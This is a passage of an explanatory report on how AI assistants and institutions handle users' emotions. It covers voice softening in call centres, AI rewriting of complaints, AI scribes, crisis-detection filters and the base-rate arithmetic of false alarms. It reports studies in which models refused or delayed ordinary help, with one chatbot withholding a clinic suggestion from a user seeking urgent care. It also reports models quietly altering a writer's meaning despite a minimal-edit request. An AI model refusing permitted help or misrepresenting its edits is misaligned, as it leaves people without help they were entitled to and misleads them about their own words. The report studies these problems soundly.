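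Suppose the office finds that it made a mistake. The assistant can now endorse her view, because somebody has checked it:

> We were wrong to take £340 from your pension, and we did it two weeks after your husband's funeral. You had every reason to be furious. We'll pay it back on 3 June. I've also reported that you rang four times and nobody fixed this.

If the deduction was correct, she needs the reason and a way to challenge it:

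> We took the £340 because we overpaid you by that amount in March. You want it back, and you're furious that we took it two weeks after your husband's funeral. I can't return it, but you can appeal until 14 June. Shall I start the appeal now and include the timing and your four calls?

This last reply may not calm her down, but it doesn't tell her that her anger was a mistake. The office may have been entitled to the money but wrong to take it so soon after a funeral.

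## What happens to emotion when an assistant rewrites or passes on a message?

The caseworker who decides whether to return £340 to a pensioner may never read the complaint as she wrote it. A drafting assistant may have polished it before she sent it, and the pension office's software may have shortened it before the caseworker opened it. If the office's software changes how angry she sounds, neither of them is likely to notice, because she doesn't see the shortened version and the caseworker may not see the one she sent.

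### Softening a caller's voice

SoftVoice alters speech in this way while the caller is still talking. SoftBank, a Japanese telecoms company, launched it for call centres on 2 February 2026. According to SoftBank (2026), the software analyses features such as pitch and intensity and makes an aggressive voice calmer before the operator hears it. The words stay the same. SoftBank trained the system on 60,000 hours of recorded voices, including shouting, according to Asia News Network's *Japan’s SoftBank launches AI service for call centres* (2026).

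In SoftBank's own tests, the altered voices scored more than 30 percent lower than the originals on an index of perceived anger. The company found no measurable harm to call quality or the time operators spent on calls. Asia News Network reported a 30 percent drop in employees' mental burden instead. That would be a more important finding, but SoftBank's figure measures only how angry callers sounded.

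There is a good case for protecting the operators. From October 2026, Japanese law requires employers to protect workers from harassment by customers, known as *kasuhara*. An operator who has been shouted at all morning may also listen badly to the next caller, who has done nothing wrong. Softening a caller's voice is also gentler on the caller than hanging up.

A SoftBank official told reporters that harassment is often hard to distinguish from legitimate complaints, so it helps to remove only the upsetting part. But if the company can't tell the two apart, SoftVoice will soften both. SoftBank's *Our Approach to Customer Harassment* describes abuse of its staff as very rare. If that is true of other companies, most of the angry callers whose voices SoftVoice changes will probably have an ordinary complaint.

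### Does a calmer voice mean the same thing?

SoftBank says the meaning of the speech remains intact. This is true of the words, but people also use tone to show how they mean them. A caller who has just learned that her fourth call achieved nothing might say, "Well, that's brilliant," and only her voice would show that she isn't pleased. *SoftBank AI will soften complaining customers’ voices for BPOs*, an article about an earlier version, reports that the system learns expressions such as yelling and sarcasm, and makes pitch and inflection gentler. If it removed the sarcasm from "that's brilliant", the operator might think she was thanking them.

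Urgency could also be lost, because "I need that money by Friday" can be a preference or a plea depending on how the caller says it. Frightened people also raise their voices, so software that measures pitch and intensity might mistake fear for aggression. An operator also needs to hear whether a caller who says "Fine, leave it" is satisfied or has given up.

The tests SoftBank describes don't check whether operators who hear a softened call can still tell what the caller wants, how urgent it is and whether the caller means what they say. Researchers could test this by playing operators the original and softened versions of the same calls and asking them those questions. The unchanged call times are weak evidence that operators weren't badly confused. A 30 percent reduction also leaves much of the anger audible, so an operator would often still know that a caller was angry.

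Neither SoftBank's launch announcement nor the news report mentions telling callers that software is changing their voices. According to SoftBank's notice for its call-recording service, both people on a recorded mobile call hear a message about the recording as soon as the call connects. A similar message could tell callers about SoftVoice.

Callers need to know that the operator will hear a calmer version of them, because they rely on their voices to show how serious a problem is. If they knew, they could say "I'm furious" instead. They don't need a veto, since operators have an interest in not being shouted at. But the operator's screen could still show that the caller had raised their voice.

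### Taking the anger out of text

*Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (Inoshita, 2026) used an OpenAI model to rewrite 800 news items in calmer language. Average anger, as scored by a program that classifies emotion, fell by about 29 percent, mostly because the model had replaced words like "outrage" with neutral ones.

World news barely changed in overall intensity because words like "attack" and "explosion" were part of the facts. Similarly, an editor could delete "I'm furious" from the pension message, but a deduction two weeks after a funeral would still be upsetting to read about, and only leaving out the funeral would make it less upsetting.

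Inoshita also used software to check whether each calmer version followed logically from the original, and 95 percent did in the plainer of two rewriting modes. This check detects contradictions but not omissions. For example, "Some money left a customer's pension" follows from the pension message but leaves out nearly everything the writer wanted to say.

### Models add emotion too

A model that edits a calm text may make it more emotional. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised the essay without AI after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

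They counted words that a standard dictionary links to particular emotions, or to positive or negative feeling. The students' revisions typically changed each count by less than 5 percent. The models increased positive words by 37 to 54 percent, words linked to trust by 17 to 53 percent, and negative words by 24 to 38 percent. (The paper's introduction describes this as roughly a doubling, which the figures don't support.)

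A text can contain more emotional words and still sound detached, which may have happened here. The models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent and made the essays more impersonal and academic. In a complaint, this sort of edit turns "I've rung four times" into "Four calls have been made", which leaves out who made them.

Asking for a lighter edit didn't prevent the changes. Models told to make only minimal edits still cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent. One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the advantages didn't outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked to fix only the grammar, wrote instead that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready but added that this would be true only until the cars could be introduced efficiently.

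Complaints are usually angrier than student essays, and a model may make them calmer. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had GPT-4o mini rewrite complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in a plain, polite style while keeping every claim and request at its original strength. On scales from 0 to 1, the rewritten complaints scored 0.14 lower for emotion and 0.38 higher for formality. The two studies used different models and instructions, but together they suggest that models move writing towards a moderate, pleasant tone, making flat text warmer and heated text calmer.

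### Formal and warm emails

In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a similar tendency in office emails. They built a game in which the player acts as a human resources officer and handles five awkward situations by email, such as refusing a valued new employee a private office. GPT-4o played the recipients and judged whether each email achieved its aim.

Across more than 600 emails, those written by models were mostly formal and empathetic, while those written by people varied much more. When models rewrote people's emails, they moved them towards the models' usual style, and the emails that differed most from it changed the most.

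People writing alone succeeded 23.5 percent of the time, while the two best models succeeded 48 and 54 percent of the time. Rewriting often changed the result. In the private office scenario, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku each succeeded about 40 percent of the time when writing the email from scratch and nearly always when rewriting a person's email. The person seems to have supplied the right message, and the model seems to have added a tone that the judge liked.

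But the judge was also a model, and other models sometimes disagreed with it. The task also favours warmth, because a human resources officer has to refuse people without driving them away. The person writing to the pension office doesn't need to keep the office happy. Nguyen and colleagues themselves suggest that a customer complaining to a bureaucratic company may have to use very strong words to get through.

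A model may be poor at writing those words. The researchers asked one of Alibaba's smaller Qwen 3 models to rewrite emails to score 1 out of 7 for both empathy and formality. It failed until they showed it blunt emails written by people. Larger or newer models may do better, but someone who asks a drafting assistant for an angry letter should check that the result is still angry.

### Do edited complaints get better results?

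The pension writer might accept a cooler letter if it got her £340 back. The best evidence comes from *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026), which analysed 1,134,512 complaints to the CFPB from 2015 to March 2024. By the end of that period, detection software classed 9.8 percent of new complaints as probably AI-written. After ChatGPT's release, firms gave relief, such as money or a correction, for 49.3 percent of complaints that looked AI-written and 39.9 percent of those that looked human-written.

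People who use AI may differ from people who don't, so the researchers made a second estimate from differences between neighbourhoods. Complaints were more likely to be AI-written where more households had internet access and where more residents spoke a language other than English at home. Before ChatGPT, neither factor had predicted who got relief. If both affected relief only through AI use, AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points. Nobody can fully verify that assumption, but the researchers also ran experiments that don't depend on it.

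For two of the experiments, ChatGPT edited 20 real complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional, without changing the facts. Participants read some of the original and edited complaints and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer compensation. The edited complaints scored about 0.3 points higher, both with the general public and with people who had worked in finance. In a third experiment, which used new complaints and kept the edited versions the same length as the originals, the gain was 0.17 points.

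The edits had a purpose other than calming a complaint down, although these gains are often taken as a reason to do that. When Shin and colleagues asked people what they would want to improve in such complaints, clarity came top and politeness scored much lower. All three kinds of edit helped. Some edits probably removed angry words, but the experiments didn't isolate the effect of doing so. The results support helping the pension writer set out the dates and amounts, but they don't show whether she would do better without "I'm furious".

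The advantage may also have shrunk since 2024. *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*, a UA.News summary of a Guardian report, quotes the head of a body for council lawyers, who estimates that most complaints are now ten times longer than the old average of two pages. Some cite laws that don't apply in Britain. Staff who have read many polished letters that get the law wrong may stop taking polish as a sign of a good case.

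Some complaints now go to software first. Priest had three AI systems choose remedies for 1,000 complaints, each rewritten in 36 styles to suggest writers of different ages, backgrounds and education. Changing relevant facts affected the decisions 49 to 387 times as much as the largest difference between groups of writers. Yet two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3 percent of the time, and rewriting every complaint in one standard style didn't make individual decisions more stable. A writer can't rely on a calmer style to get a better decision from such a system, though clear facts should help.

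The rewriting model was also told to preserve every fact, but it sometimes failed. Two other models compared samples of rewrites in the 36 styles with the originals. One flagged a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3 percent of the samples, and the other in 11.7 percent. The two often disagreed about which rewrites contained such changes, so the true rate is uncertain. Plain, polite rewrites did better, and at least one model flagged a change in 6.5 percent of them.

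Many of the flagged changes in the 36 styles concerned amounts, certainty or who was responsible. Softening a complaint can easily alter the last two, as when "You took £340" becomes "There appears to have been a deduction."

### Notes about other people's feelings

Someone who drafts a letter with AI can at least read it before sending it, but people seldom get to check the notes a professional's software makes about them.

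British social workers have quickly taken up AI tools that record a conversation and write the official document from it. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 local authorities were using one such tool in 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, held 39 interviews about these tools, mostly with social workers. Oliver Bruff, one of its researchers, described the results at a webinar, transcribed in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*.

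One social worker found that the tool had recorded symptoms of suicidal ideation, although nobody had discussed it. The social worker removed the passage before it reached the council's system. Some notes also obscured real emotions, mentioning the weather or somebody's pets when the social worker wanted them to cover the parents' intense arguments and the child's distress about them.

Bruff's interviews can't show how often this happens. Interviewees were confident they caught the mistakes in their own notes, but worried about their colleagues' notes. Some spent two minutes checking a document, while others went through it line by line and saved no time. An uncaught error could do harm for years, because later readers have no reason to doubt it. Parker warns that faulty notes could end up as evidence in court.

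Medical notes written by AI scribes can lose emotion. University of Edinburgh researchers reviewed 27 articles and found that scribes help to capture what patients say but can miss facial expressions, gestures and emotional state, according to the university's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences*. A patient who says "I'm coping" while crying may be recorded as coping. The summaries also tend to favour clinical information over the patient's own story. Ostherr, Engebretsen and Woods argue that a scribe is more like another clinician in the room than a stenographer because it selects what to include, Durham University reports.

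Overstretched social workers can write poor notes too, and Parker accepts that AI notes, used responsibly, may be as good or better. Many social workers told the institute that they paid more attention to people when they didn't have to write. A fair test would compare AI notes with the notes social workers actually write, and check whether the emotions in each match the conversation.

When thousands of people write about the same subject, software usually sorts what they say by theme. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the British government's Consult tool sorted more than 50,000 responses about the water industry in around two hours, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. A list of themes can show how many people objected to higher bills, but not whether they were mildly annoyed or frightened of losing their homes, unless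 somebody designs it to. Some British councils are also considering AI summaries of long complaints, partly because AI has made complaints longer.

### Two summaries of the pension message

Suppose a pension office's software summarises the message about the £340 like this:

> Recently bereaved customer is distressed about a pension deduction and would like it looked into. Has been in touch before.

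It sounds considerate, and a caseworker who read it might well send condolences and a leaflet about how deductions work. A faithful summary would lead to a different response:

> Customer says we took £340 from her pension two weeks after her husband's funeral. She has rung four times. She is furious and wants the money back.

The table shows what happened to each part of her message.

| Part of the message | Unfaithful summary | Faithful summary |
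|---|---|---|
| Facts | Loses the amount and the timing | Keeps both |
| Request | "Would like it looked into" | "Wants the money back" |
| Judgment | Gone, because nobody took anything | "Says we took" |
| Emotion | "Distressed", apparently about her loss | "Furious" |
| Urgency | "Has been in touch before" | Four calls |

In the unfaithful version, the change from "furious" to "distressed" makes the other changes harder to spot. A distressed widow who would like something looked into is believable, so the caseworker has no reason to open the original. In the faithful version, the word "says" keeps her accusation without confirming it.

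A summary can also make a message sound more hostile than it was. "Hostile customer accuses staff of stealing from her" keeps the anger and the accusation, but wrongly implies that she was insulting. Staff who are worried about harassment might even give her a warning.

The faithful summary is slightly longer than the message itself, so the software should pass on the original when a message is this short. A summary is useful for a twenty-page complaint, but it should still quote the writer on what she wants and how she feels, and link to the full text. Anything the software adds, such as a guess that she may need bereavement support, belongs in a separate note.

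### What needs the sender's agreement

People seem willing to let software record them if somebody checks the result. Jed Meers of the University of York described an experiment at the same CELCIS webinar. English carers read about a social care assessment in which the social worker either took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked its summary, or used the tool with no mention of checking. Ratings were much lower on nearly every measure when checking wasn't mentioned. With checking, the carers rated the AI tool above handwritten notes for transparency, but below them for privacy and for treating the person as more than a case. Many of those who commented also wanted a clear chance to consent. The assessment was imaginary, however, and people in a real one may find it harder to refuse.

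Staff who check messages are better at catching invented facts than softened feelings, because a caseworker who wasn't in the conversation can't tell that "furious" was changed to "distressed". The sender would recognize the change, so the more an assistant alters the force of a message, the more it needs the sender's agreement.

An assistant that passes a message to an institution can usually shorten or translate it without asking the sender. It should keep the facts, the request, whom the sender holds responsible, any emotion the sender named and how strong it was, and the sender's earlier attempts to get help. If it can't ask the sender about a change to one of these, as when the message is a scanned letter, it shouldn't make the change.

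A drafting assistant has more freedom, because the user can say no. Suppose the pension writer asks for a more polite version. The assistant might offer this:

> You took £340 from my pension two weeks after my husband's funeral. I've rung four times. Please return the £340.

Or it might offer this:

> I am writing about a recent deduction from my pension. I would be grateful if you could look into it at your earliest convenience.

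Both versions are more polite than what she wrote. The first removes her fury and adds "please", which is roughly what she asked for. The second also drops her claim to the money. Her agreement to a change of tone doesn't cover a weaker request.

She might not notice the difference. In another part of their research, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a model. People who had the model write much of their essay were more likely to end up neutral on the question than people without access to it, and felt the essay was less in their own voice. Yet they were about as satisfied with it. They had chosen how much to rely on the model, so some may have had weaker opinions to begin with. Even so, a user may like a draft without noticing what it leaves out.

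Before a user sends a rewritten message, the assistant should show it beside the original and say which changes affect the meaning: "I've taken out 'I'm furious' and changed 'I want it back' to 'Please return the £340.' Shall I put either back?" Marking every changed word would help less, because a model often changes most of them. The assistant can miss some of its own changes, so the original has to stay on the screen, with a button to send it as it is.

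If she asks which version will work better, the assistant can tell her that clearer complaints tend to do better, but that the effect of leaving out the anger is uncertain. She may decide to keep the anger in.

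## When should a user's emotion change what the assistant or the institution does?

Suppose the woman who lost £340 from her pension keeps "I'm furious" in her complaint. The office then has to decide whether her anger should change anything besides the wording of its reply. It could answer her sooner, pass her to a member of staff, or treat her complaint like any other.

Whether a user's emotion should change the response depends on what it shows about the user's situation. Most upset users need only what they asked for. Some are upset because of a practical problem that the institution could help with if it noticed, and a few are in danger.

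### Upset, need and danger

The pension message as she wrote it shows ordinary upset. Her fury is worth acknowledging, but it isn't a reason to put her ahead of someone who lost £340 and wrote calmly. Her four failed calls are a reason to do so, whatever her tone.

Suppose she adds, "My rent is due on Friday and I can't pay it." This practical need should change what the office does. The assistant should flag the deadline to staff, tell her whether anyone can decide by Friday, and mention any emergency payment she could claim. Confusion is also a reason to offer practical help. Someone who writes "I've read your letter three times and I still don't know what I did wrong" may sound desperate, but mostly needs an explanation of the letter.

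If she adds, "I can't see the point in going on," the message contains a distress signal, though an ambiguous one. She may mean going on with the complaint or going on living. The assistant can ask her which she means, and she loses little by answering.

A distress signal needn't concern suicide. "I won't have money for food next week" describes a need the office has a few days to meet. "There's no food in the house" may mean the user is already in danger, but she needs food or money today, and a suicide helpline number wouldn't help her.

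### Handing over without dropping the request

*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) presents instructions for language models, written with clinicians, that separate three levels of concern. In a crisis, the model puts immediate safety first and directs the person to crisis services and people they trust. At the middle level, it validates the person's feelings, asks directly whether they are safe and encourages them to seek support. At the lowest level, it responds with empathy and doesn't escalate unnecessarily. The model doesn't attempt a clinical assessment at any level.

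A pension assistant can follow the same pattern. It could reply to the ambiguous line like this:

> You said you can't see the point in going on. Are you thinking about ending your life? If you might hurt yourself now, call 999. You can also call Samaritans free on 116 123 at any time. I'm asking a colleague to join this chat. I've told them about the £340 and your four calls, and we'll still look into the deduction.

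Without the last sentence, she might think that mentioning her state of mind had ended her complaint. The assistant should promise her a colleague only if one is available. At night, it may have to tell her when somebody will contact her and give her emergency numbers to use until then.

The note to staff should quote her exact words, give her answer to the question, and list the £340 as unresolved. The person who checks on her safety may have no authority over deductions, so someone else needs to be responsible for the money.

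A chatbot can fail someone even when it directs them to the right kind of help. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026), two experts rated twelve long conversations between older models and people acting out medical scenarios. In one, the user asked for urgent medical help. The chatbot said it couldn't give any and asked whether she needed anything that didn't require medical expertise. It suggested an urgent care clinic only after she had sent five messages, including one saying she had almost fainted. The researchers note that a patient could take such replies as rejection or even hostility. The chatbot was right that she needed a doctor, but she also wanted to know which service to use and how soon.

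### Missed danger and false alarms

An assistant can follow these instructions only if it notices the signal. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compares three filters that check messages for signs of a mental health crisis. Verily, the health technology company where most of the researchers work, made one of them, and the other two are general-purpose filters from OpenAI and NVIDIA. The researchers tested all three on 1,800 messages written by language models and 794 written by people. Clinicians had labelled half of each set as crises.

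| Filter | Crises missed, AI-written set | False alarms, AI-written set | Crises missed, human-written set | False alarms, human-written set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 14.1% |
| OpenAI | 58.1% | 0.1% | 11.8% | 10.1% |
| NVIDIA | 24.1% | 24.4% | 9.3% | 11.4% |

Verily's filter did best on the AI-written messages, which the company had created. On the human-written ones, it still missed very few crises but raised false alarms far more often. The two general-purpose filters missed crises partly because they don't cover some of the kinds that Verily's does, such as neglect.

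The AI-written set was also easier to filter than a pension office's inbox. Half of its messages were crisis messages, and about 91 percent of those stated the risk outright. The other half were about things like appointments, billing and test results. A filter could do well on the set without having to tell a furious person from one in danger.

An assistant that notices danger may still reply badly. Goel and colleagues had eight models answer 3,247 social media posts, most of them by people describing suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, failed to engage with 21 to 28 percent of them, depending on the source of the posts. Two other models did this less often, and the remaining five, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, hardly ever did. Faulty replies were a bigger problem than refusals. Depending on the model, 18 to 64 percent of replies to the Reddit posts had at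 least one fault, most often inattention to what the person had said.

Telling the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts made them engage more, but didn't reliably make their replies safer. Giving them the clinicians' instructions reduced faults and refusals. Another model did the scoring, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, an operator that buys a good detector also needs to write down what the assistant should do when it flags a message.

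Developers report better results from their own tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. The share of responses about suicide and self-harm that met the company's standards rose from 77 to 91 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built such tests around cases its models were getting wrong, so these figures don't mean that ChatGPT mishandled 9 percent of real conversations about suicide.

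Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes tests that separate clearly dangerous requests, harmless requests and ambiguous messages. According to a summary of the document, the company's Claude 4.5 models, which it has since replaced, responded appropriately to between 98.6 and 99.3 percent of the clearly dangerous requests and refused at most 0.075 percent of the harmless ones. Refusals are only one kind of false alarm, and a model that answered a billing question but added an unnecessary helpline number would pass this test. The harmless requests concerned topics such as suicide prevention research, so the results don't show how the models treat an angry complaint.

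Ambiguous messages are harder to judge. OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* says that signs of risk can be subtle, spread over several messages or buried in an otherwise ordinary conversation. The company tried giving the model summaries of earlier safety concerns. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries, so some extra vigilance may not make ordinary replies worse.

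### When most alarms are wrong

Even an accurate filter will raise mostly false alarms if few people are in danger. Suppose a pension office has 100,000 chats, and in 0.2 percent of them the person is in danger. Its filter catches 90 percent of those people and wrongly flags 3 percent of everyone else. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In danger | 180 | 20 | 200 |
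| Not in danger | 2,994 | 96,806 | 99,800 |
| Total | 3,174 | 96,826 | 100,000 |

Only 180 of the 3,174 flags, about 6 percent, are correct. Catching all 200 people in danger would barely raise that share. Cutting the false alarm rate from 3 percent to 0.3 percent would raise it to about 38 percent.

The invented 0.2 percent is close to the one published figure. KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm* reports OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. But that is a share of users, and people tell ChatGPT things they might never tell a pension office.

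Where 0.2 percent of people are in danger, about 20 percent of the Verily filter's flags would be correct if it performed as it did on the AI-written messages. If it performed as it did on the human-written messages, only 1.4 percent would be correct, because it would flag about 14,000 people who were not in danger. An operator therefore can't rely on a vendor's accuracy figures and has to test the filter on messages from its own users.

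A flag can be informative even when it is usually wrong. In the invented example, the chance that someone is in danger is 1 in 500 before a flag and about 1 in 18 after one. That justifies a small step that the person can easily ignore or correct, such as asking whether they are safe or giving a helpline number after answering their question. If the number replaces the answer, the referral may be paternalistic. A flag could also justify having trained staff read the message. At five minutes each, reading all 3,174 flagged messages would take about 265 hours.

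When only 6 percent of flagged users are in danger, a flag alone doesn't justify locking the chat or sending the police. The institution would do this to about 16 people who are not in danger for every one who is, so staff should check first. But the 6 percent is an average over all flags. Someone who writes "I've just taken all my tablets" is far more likely to be in danger than someone flagged for "I'm at the end of my rope", and the assistant should treat the first message as an emergency immediately.

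The filter also misses 20 people in this example, so every user needs an easy way to reach a person, whether or not the filter flags them.

Developers have reasons to accept many false alarms, because missing a real danger can lead to a death or a lawsuit. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their state courts. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged young users to harm themselves, reinforced delusions and helped people plan violence, and that the company misled consumers about its safety, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). No court has established these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson said that no system is perfect and that the company had introduced age-specific protections, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

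These suits give developers another reason to lean towards caution, since few people would sue over an unwanted helpline number. OpenAI was already doing so. It said in *Helping people when they need it most* that its classifier had sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and that it was adjusting the thresholds so that protections would trigger. A pension office that builds its assistant on such a model may inherit this caution, although its users mostly write about money. More helpline numbers also wouldn't address everything in the complaints, because the states object that ChatGPT is too agreeable as well.

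### Sorting messages by vulnerability

The DWP, the British benefits department, already screens messages for signs of danger. People who claim Universal Credit, a benefit for those on low incomes or out of work, can write to their case managers through an online journal. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a tool that checks about 2 million of these messages a month. The tool, which isn't a language model, searches for particular words and phrases, gives each a weight, and flags the message if the resulting probability of urgency is high enough.

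PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) reports that the tool caught 79.7 percent of urgent messages in 2024, but only about 15 percent of the messages it flagged were urgent. The department considers this acceptable for such a rare outcome, and the response is proportionate. A flagged message appears in red on the case manager's screen, and the case manager reads it and decides what to do. Staff still answer every other message and can add flags themselves. A false alarm therefore does little more than get someone's message read early. The old process, in which specialist staff added the flags by hand, took more than 24 hours.

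The 79.7 percent figure may be too high. The department trained and tested the tool on flags from specialists, who had flagged only messages with certain keywords. An urgent message without those words could therefore be labeled non-urgent, and the tool's failure to flag it would be counted as correct.

The Department for Work & Pensions' software for paper letters looks for eight kinds of vulnerability. For each kind, it estimates how likely a statement such as "this letter is about financial hardship" is to be true, given the text. Before launch, the department tested the software on at least 15 artificial documents for each kind of vulnerability, some publicly available examples and two real letters with personal details removed. Staff then checked its results daily and adjusted the thresholds. The department has published no error rates. Artificial letters about hardship probably mention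 it more plainly than real ones do, so we can't use these tests to estimate how many vulnerable people the software misses.

Speed is the best argument for the DWP's automated letter reader. Booth (2025) reports in a Guardian article, *White Mail The DWP's automated letter reader*, that the software takes a day to read letters that used to take people weeks. A reposted version, *‘Serious concerns’ about DWP’s use of AI to read correspondence*, points out that giving some people priority implies giving others less. The department replies, in effect, that the tool supplements its normal casework and doesn't influence anyone's benefits. Both can be true, because if the same number of staff deal with flagged letters first, the writers of the other letters may get the right decision but wait longer for it. The DWP could check this by comparing those writers' waiting times before and after the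 launch.

### When exaggeration pays

If people learn that distressed messages get faster replies, some will write more distressed messages. The Daily Upside's *Why Customer Service Needs Less Emotionally Savvy AI* reports on a mathematical model of this problem from *When Emotion AI Meets Strategic Users*, by Yu, Xue and colleagues (2026). Yu's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms and User Behaviors* (2023), contains an earlier version with the full working.

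In the model, each customer has a natural intensity, *η*, which is how upset they would sound if they had nothing to gain by it. The company wants to match its help to *η* but can observe only the intensity the customer expresses, *x*. It therefore sets each customer's help at *β₀* + *βx*, where *β* is the extra help given for each additional unit of expressed intensity.

Each unit of help is worth *s* to the customer. Exaggerating takes effort, which costs (*x* − *η*)²/*γ*, where *γ* is the customer's skill at it. One more unit of emotion therefore brings a benefit of *sβ* and an extra cost of 2(*x* − *η*)/*γ*. The customer exaggerates until the two are equal, which gives:

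*x* = *η* + *sβγ*/2

People exaggerate their emotions more when the help is worth more to them, when the company gives more attention to emotion, and when they are good at exaggerating.

Suppose *s* is 2. Ann is quite upset (*η* = 6) but a poor actor (*γ* = 1), while Ben is less upset (*η* = 4) but a good actor (*γ* = 6). If *β* is 0.5, Ann expresses 6.5 and Ben expresses 7, so Ben gets more help. If the company lowers *β* to 0.2, Ann expresses 6.2 and Ben expresses 5.2, so Ann gets more help.

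This is why Yu usually recommends that companies respond to emotion, but only weakly. Even a small response directs some help to the right people, while the losses from exaggeration and detection errors grow with the square of *β*, so they are tiny when *β* is small. This changes if the expressed anger itself does harm, as when other customers read an angry public review. Any response to emotion then brings an immediate loss, and if enough is at stake for customers, the company does best to ignore emotion altogether.

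Customers lose on average even when the company gains. The company adjusts *β₀* to keep the average amount of help the same, so customers put effort into exaggerating without getting more help overall. In Texas McCombs' *How Can (A)I Help You?*, Yu calls this a "rat race" of emotional escalation. The people who benefit tend to be naturally intense and good at exaggerating.

It also explains the surprising result that a less accurate detector can be better for society. A company relies less on a detector that makes more random errors, so its customers have less reason to exaggerate. The company is always worse off, but when the stakes are high, customers may gain more than it loses.

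Nobody has tested these predictions on a pension office's customers. The model also assumes that a company should match its help to a customer's natural emotional intensity, *η*, which suits a pension office badly. A woman who can't pay her rent but writes calmly has a low *η*, so giving her little help would count as a success under the model. Emotion would be a poor guide to her needs even if nobody ever exaggerated.

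Another theoretical paper, *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (2026), studies how to allocate scarce public resources when people misrepresent themselves to get them. It finds that when there are many applicants, the best method partly randomises who gets help among those in the middle of the range. A lottery gives people less reason to exaggerate. The paper leaves open whether this holds when some people are better at misrepresenting themselves than others, as Ben is.

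A pension office can take a simpler approach and decide who comes first from its records, which should show many of the relevant facts, such as the deduction, the payment date and the four calls. "I'm furious" can then affect how the assistant replies without moving anyone up the queue.

Having staff do the sorting wouldn't remove the influence of emotion. According to Yu's thesis, employees may give angry customers too much because they sympathize with them, or too little because they feel abused by them.

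### People who show distress quietly

Sorting by emotion also disadvantages people who don't express it in ways the software recognizes. Goel and colleagues cite simulations in which models wrote empathetic replies but missed indirect or culturally specific signs of suicide risk. Nelson and colleagues note that people often communicate distress indirectly, and cite research in which clinicians were only slightly better than chance at detecting crises. Nelson and colleagues tested only English messages, so their results may not apply to other languages.

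The DWP lists non-standard spelling as a risk for its journal tool, because a tool that looks for particular words may miss misspelled ones. This could affect people with dyslexia or limited English. The department also removed emojis from the messages it used to build the tool, although some people use them to show how they feel. To limit the harm, it relies on staff answering every message, which works only if they reply in time.

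Goel, Nguyen and colleagues found that adding a statement such as "I'm disabled" to distressed posts made little difference overall to how well models recognised suicide risk. The rest of each post stayed the same, so their experiment can't show whether models miss suicide risk in disabled people who describe distress differently. There is little direct evidence on that. Such misses would be a particular concern for software that analyses speech, because some disabilities make a person's speech flat or slow whatever they feel.

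An office can rely less on how emotional people sound by asking everyone the same practical questions, such as "Will this leave you without money for food, heating or rent?" and "Do you need an answer by a particular date?" Someone who answers yes should get priority whether they sound desperate or calm. People can lie, but an office can check a rent date more easily than a feeling. Some will be too ashamed to say yes, so staff still need to look out for them.

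An operator can also test its filter with pairs of messages that contain the same facts but differ in tone, spelling or dialect. If "My rent is due Friday and I can't pay it" is placed lower in the queue than the same sentence followed by "I'm desperate!!!", style is affecting the ranking. Staff should also read a random sample of the messages the filter didn't flag, because checking only flagged messages reveals false alarms but not the people the filter missed.

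## What do developers' rules, public guidance and the law require?

An operator has only partial control over how its assistant treats upset users. The company that developed the underlying model has trained it to behave in certain ways and publishes rules about which of these behaviors an operator or user may change. Lawmakers have added other rules, though the strictest apply to software that analyzes voices or provides companionship.

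### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants from its models in a public document called the Model Spec. The company introduced the latest version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explaining that models now need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

The new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care is the closest to empathy. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing work people can rely on. A pension assistant could meet that description without expressing any feeling, by noticing that a deduction came two weeks after a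 funeral and then tracing the money.

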